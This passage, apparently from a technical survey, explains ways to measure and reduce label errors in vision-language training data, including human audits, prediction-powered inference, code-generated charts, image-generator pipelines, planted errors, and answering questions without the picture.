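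A group may contain errors even if an audit finds none in it. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), people checked 90 of 1,400 labels on which two rounds of model review had agreed. They found two errors, both among 25 labels sampled from a group of 149, which gives an error rate of 0.85% when weighted by group size. The paper warns that this figure is not an upper limit. Even if the other 65 checks had been a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251 labels, finding no errors would rule out only rates above about 4.5%.

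Auditors can also use the results so far to choose their next sample. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) directs checks towards large groups whose results are still uncertain. It uses confidence sequences, which are error ranges that remain valid however often the auditors look at the results. With ordinary ranges, stopping as soon as the result looks good would make the labels seem more accurate than they are.

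People make mistakes as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for them with the formula

true accuracy = (r − α) / (s − α),

where r is the share of labels the auditor approves, s is the share of correct labels the auditor would approve and α is the share of wrong ones. Suppose an auditor approves 95% of labels but is known to approve 99% of correct ones and 40% of wrong ones. The true accuracy is then (95 − 40) / (99 − 40) = 93.2%, so the error rate is 6.8% rather than 5%.

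An earlier audit by Larson and colleagues sampled 1,000 training documents from each category and estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong, while the full review of the training documents found 9.0%. They suggest that one possible reason for the difference is that some patterns become visible only after reviewers have seen many similar items.

A human audit can detect every kind of shared visual error, as long as people can see the answer in the picture. People rarely make the expectation errors that models make, and disagreement between two auditors can reveal ambiguous questions. But auditing a sample only measures the error rate. Wrong labels outside the sample stay in the dataset unless the audit reveals a pattern that the team can search for.

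### Correcting a model's estimate with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small human audit with a model's verdicts on the whole dataset. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that uses it to evaluate AI systems. To estimate label precision, the formula is

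precision = J + (H − j),

where J is the share of all kept labels that a judge model approves, j is the share it approves in a random sample, and H is the share that people find correct in the same sample. The part in brackets corrects the judge's average error.

Suppose a judge approves 96.0% of 100,000 kept labels. People check a random sample of 500 and find that 460 (92.0%) are correct, while the judge approved 477 (95.4%) of the same 500. The corrected estimate of the share of kept labels that are correct is 96.0 + (92.0 − 95.4) = 92.6%.

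To calculate the margin of error, the team also needs to know where the judge and the people disagreed. Suppose the judge approved 22 labels that people found wrong and rejected five that they found correct. The margin is then about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the human sample alone. Without the judge, the team would need about 700 human checks instead of 500 to get the same margin.

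The saving is modest because the judge missed more than half of the 40 wrong labels. A judge that approved every label would save nothing, but the estimate would still be valid. A judge whose verdicts were mostly noise would widen the margin. A later version called PPI++ reduces this problem by adjusting the weight of the judge's verdicts:

precision = H + λ × (J − j).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human sample. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74.

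The method accounts for errors that the judge shares with the filter, because people find them in the sample. It doesn't identify the wrong labels outside the sample. The correction can also fail if the sample isn't random. For instance, if people checked only disputed labels, the difference between H and j would not apply to the rest.

### Labels that are correct by construction

Instead of checking a label against a picture, a pipeline can create the picture from the label. Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Chart-CoCa*, do this for charts:

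1. A VLM describes a real chart.
2. The same model writes plotting code based on the description.
3. A computer runs the code, which draws a new chart. If the code fails, the model tries again, up to five times in total.
4. A program reads facts such as the title, the axis labels and the number of lines directly from the plotting software, and matches them to prepared questions.
5. The model rewords the questions and answers for variety.

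The labels can be correct even if the first description is wrong, because they describe the new chart, not the original. As in tool-verified voting, running code produces a result that no model has to guess.

Jiang and Luo trained InternVL2-8B on these charts and tested it on 1,000 real ones from scientific papers. Chart-CoCa also trains the model to read five of its earlier answers before giving a final one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

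| Version | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 23.6 |
| Majority of five answers, no training | 61.4 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary training on the new charts | 59.0 | 21.9 |
| Chart-CoCa | 69.6 | 31.6 |
| Chart-CoCa with labels taken from descriptions instead of code | 60.4 | 26.1 |

Generating the data took about three hours, and training took about two. Taking the labels from code added 9.2 points on descriptive questions and 5.5 on reasoning questions. But ordinary training on the same labels made the model worse at reasoning, and its accuracy on counting questions fell from 61.8% to 44.5%. Correct labels were not enough to teach the skills that real charts require, because the prepared questions cover only basic elements of a chart.

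This method prevents perception errors in the labels, whether they come from a model seeing what it expects or missing small details. It can still produce a bad question if, for example, two lines overlap completely and the program counts two although a viewer can see only one. The model that rewords the answers could also introduce a mistake, and the pipeline drops charts whose code never runs.

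Code cannot easily draw a realistic street or kitchen, so *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator. GPT-5.2 wrote a question, its answer and a description of a picture in which that answer would be true. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether it matched a short statement of the fact. The pipeline could edit a rejected picture and try again, and it dropped the item if that failed.

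The labels are correct only if the generator follows its instructions, which it often doesn't. In a hand check of 140 pictures, 31 did not match their labels. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 30 of these, along with 10 that did match, so 99 of the 100 it accepted were correctly labeled. From a sample this size, the true error rate among accepted pictures could be about 0.2% to 5.4%, or 20 to 540 mislabeled pictures in the finished set of 10,000. In the one wrongly accepted picture, a sailboat's bow points right although the label says left. Models often share mistakes about direction, so a second checking model might have accepted it too.

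After training on the 10,000 pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 66.0% to 76.5% on CV-Bench-3D, a set of questions about depth and distance in existing images, and from 35.3% to 42.0% on the paired questions of MMVP. Its score rose less on RealWorldQA, a test on photographs of everyday scenes, from 65.0% to 66.9%. Two other models gained 1.6 points each on that test. Qwen's scores on two general benchmarks fell by about a point.

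The check improved scores less than the pictures did. With 1,000 pictures of one type, training on checked ones raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.6 points compared with training on unchecked ones. In another version, Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked its own training pictures, which came from an open image generator, and still reached 75.2% on CV-Bench-3D.

Zhou and colleagues also compared training on real photographs with training on generated copies. One model captioned each photograph, another wrote questions from the caption, and an image generator drew a new picture from the same caption. With identical questions and answers, training on the generated pictures scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than training on the photographs on all five benchmarks reported. This is possibly because a false caption gives a photograph a wrong label but can become true in the new picture. If the caption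 says a three-legged dog has four legs, the generator will probably draw four, which makes the label correct but removes the unusual dog from the training set.

### Planting known errors

A team can also test its filter with errors it has made on purpose. It takes items whose answers people have confirmed, changes some of the answers, and mixes all the items with the ordinary candidates. The filter's catch rate is the share of planted errors it removes. If it removes 170 of 200, the catch rate is 85%, with a likely range of about 79% to 90%. The confirmed items with unchanged answers show how many correct labels the filter removes by mistake. The team pays for the human answers only once and can reuse the items to test every new filter.

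The result depends heavily on which errors the team plants. On the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, models gave the familiar count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time. If a checker with these rates answers the question itself and the filter requires an exact match, the filter would catch a planted familiar count 60.9% of the time and any other planted wrong count at least 88.6% of the time. Planting random wrong answers would therefore make the filter look much better at stopping shared errors than it is.

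The best source of realistic errors to plant is a human audit of the same pipeline. A list of known weaknesses is another source. To build a benchmark of faulty reasoning, *MMErroR* (2026) has a model write explanations that each contain one error from a fixed list, such as misreading the picture or misunderstanding the question. A similar list could help the team choose which errors to plant. Planted errors can measure how well a filter catches the types of error that the team includes, such as expectation errors or missed details, but they can't reveal types that nobody has thought of.

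### Questions without the picture and a judge with the answer

Asking a question without its picture shows whether a model can answer from the wording alone. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) replaces the picture with a plain white one. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar test for DatBench, the company DatologyAI's cleaned collection of 33 visual datasets, in which 27 small open models answered every question without the picture. For most open questions, one model's correct answer was enough for removal. The threshold for multiple-choice questions was higher, often six models.

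A limit of six is too low for questions with four options. If 27 models guessed independently, more than six of them would be right 53% of the time, so the test would remove over half of the questions that require the picture. Real models' guesses are not independent, so the actual share would differ.

In a labelling pipeline, the test can catch shared errors that come from the wording, such as green bananas labelled "yellow", but it will also drop correct labels for yellow bananas. It does not catch errors that come from expectations set by the picture, such as a label that wrongly gives the usual number of rings in a car's logo when the question doesn't name the car.

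DatBench's other check is a middle ground between a model's verdict and a human audit. When all the models answer a question wrongly even with the picture, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, gets the picture, the question and the reference answer. It judges whether the reference answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the picture lacks detail. The outside information is the reference answer, which in many of these datasets comes from people.

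| Type of question | Removed as answerable without the picture | Removed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| General | 72.1% | 1.0% |
| Charts | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| Mathematics and logic | 47.8% | 5.9% |
| Counting | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Spatial | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| All nine types | 53.9% | 3.0% |

Across datasets, the judge's discard rate ranged from almost zero to 49.8%, the rate for questions about surveillance video. The judge removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The prompt told the judge to reject an answer when in doubt, so these figures are not confirmed error rates. DatologyAI attributes the high discard rate for spatial questions mainly to low resolution, but the judge gave that reason for only half of the spatial questions it discarded and marked 92% of them as ambiguous.

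The judge can recognise some answers it could not have found itself, and it can flag ambiguity and missing detail. But a question reaches it only if every other model disagrees with the reference answer, so a wrong label goes unreviewed if even one of them repeats it. This matters less for labels written by people, whose mistakes models are less likely to repeat. When a VLM writes the labels, the errors it shares with other models are the least likely to reach the judge.
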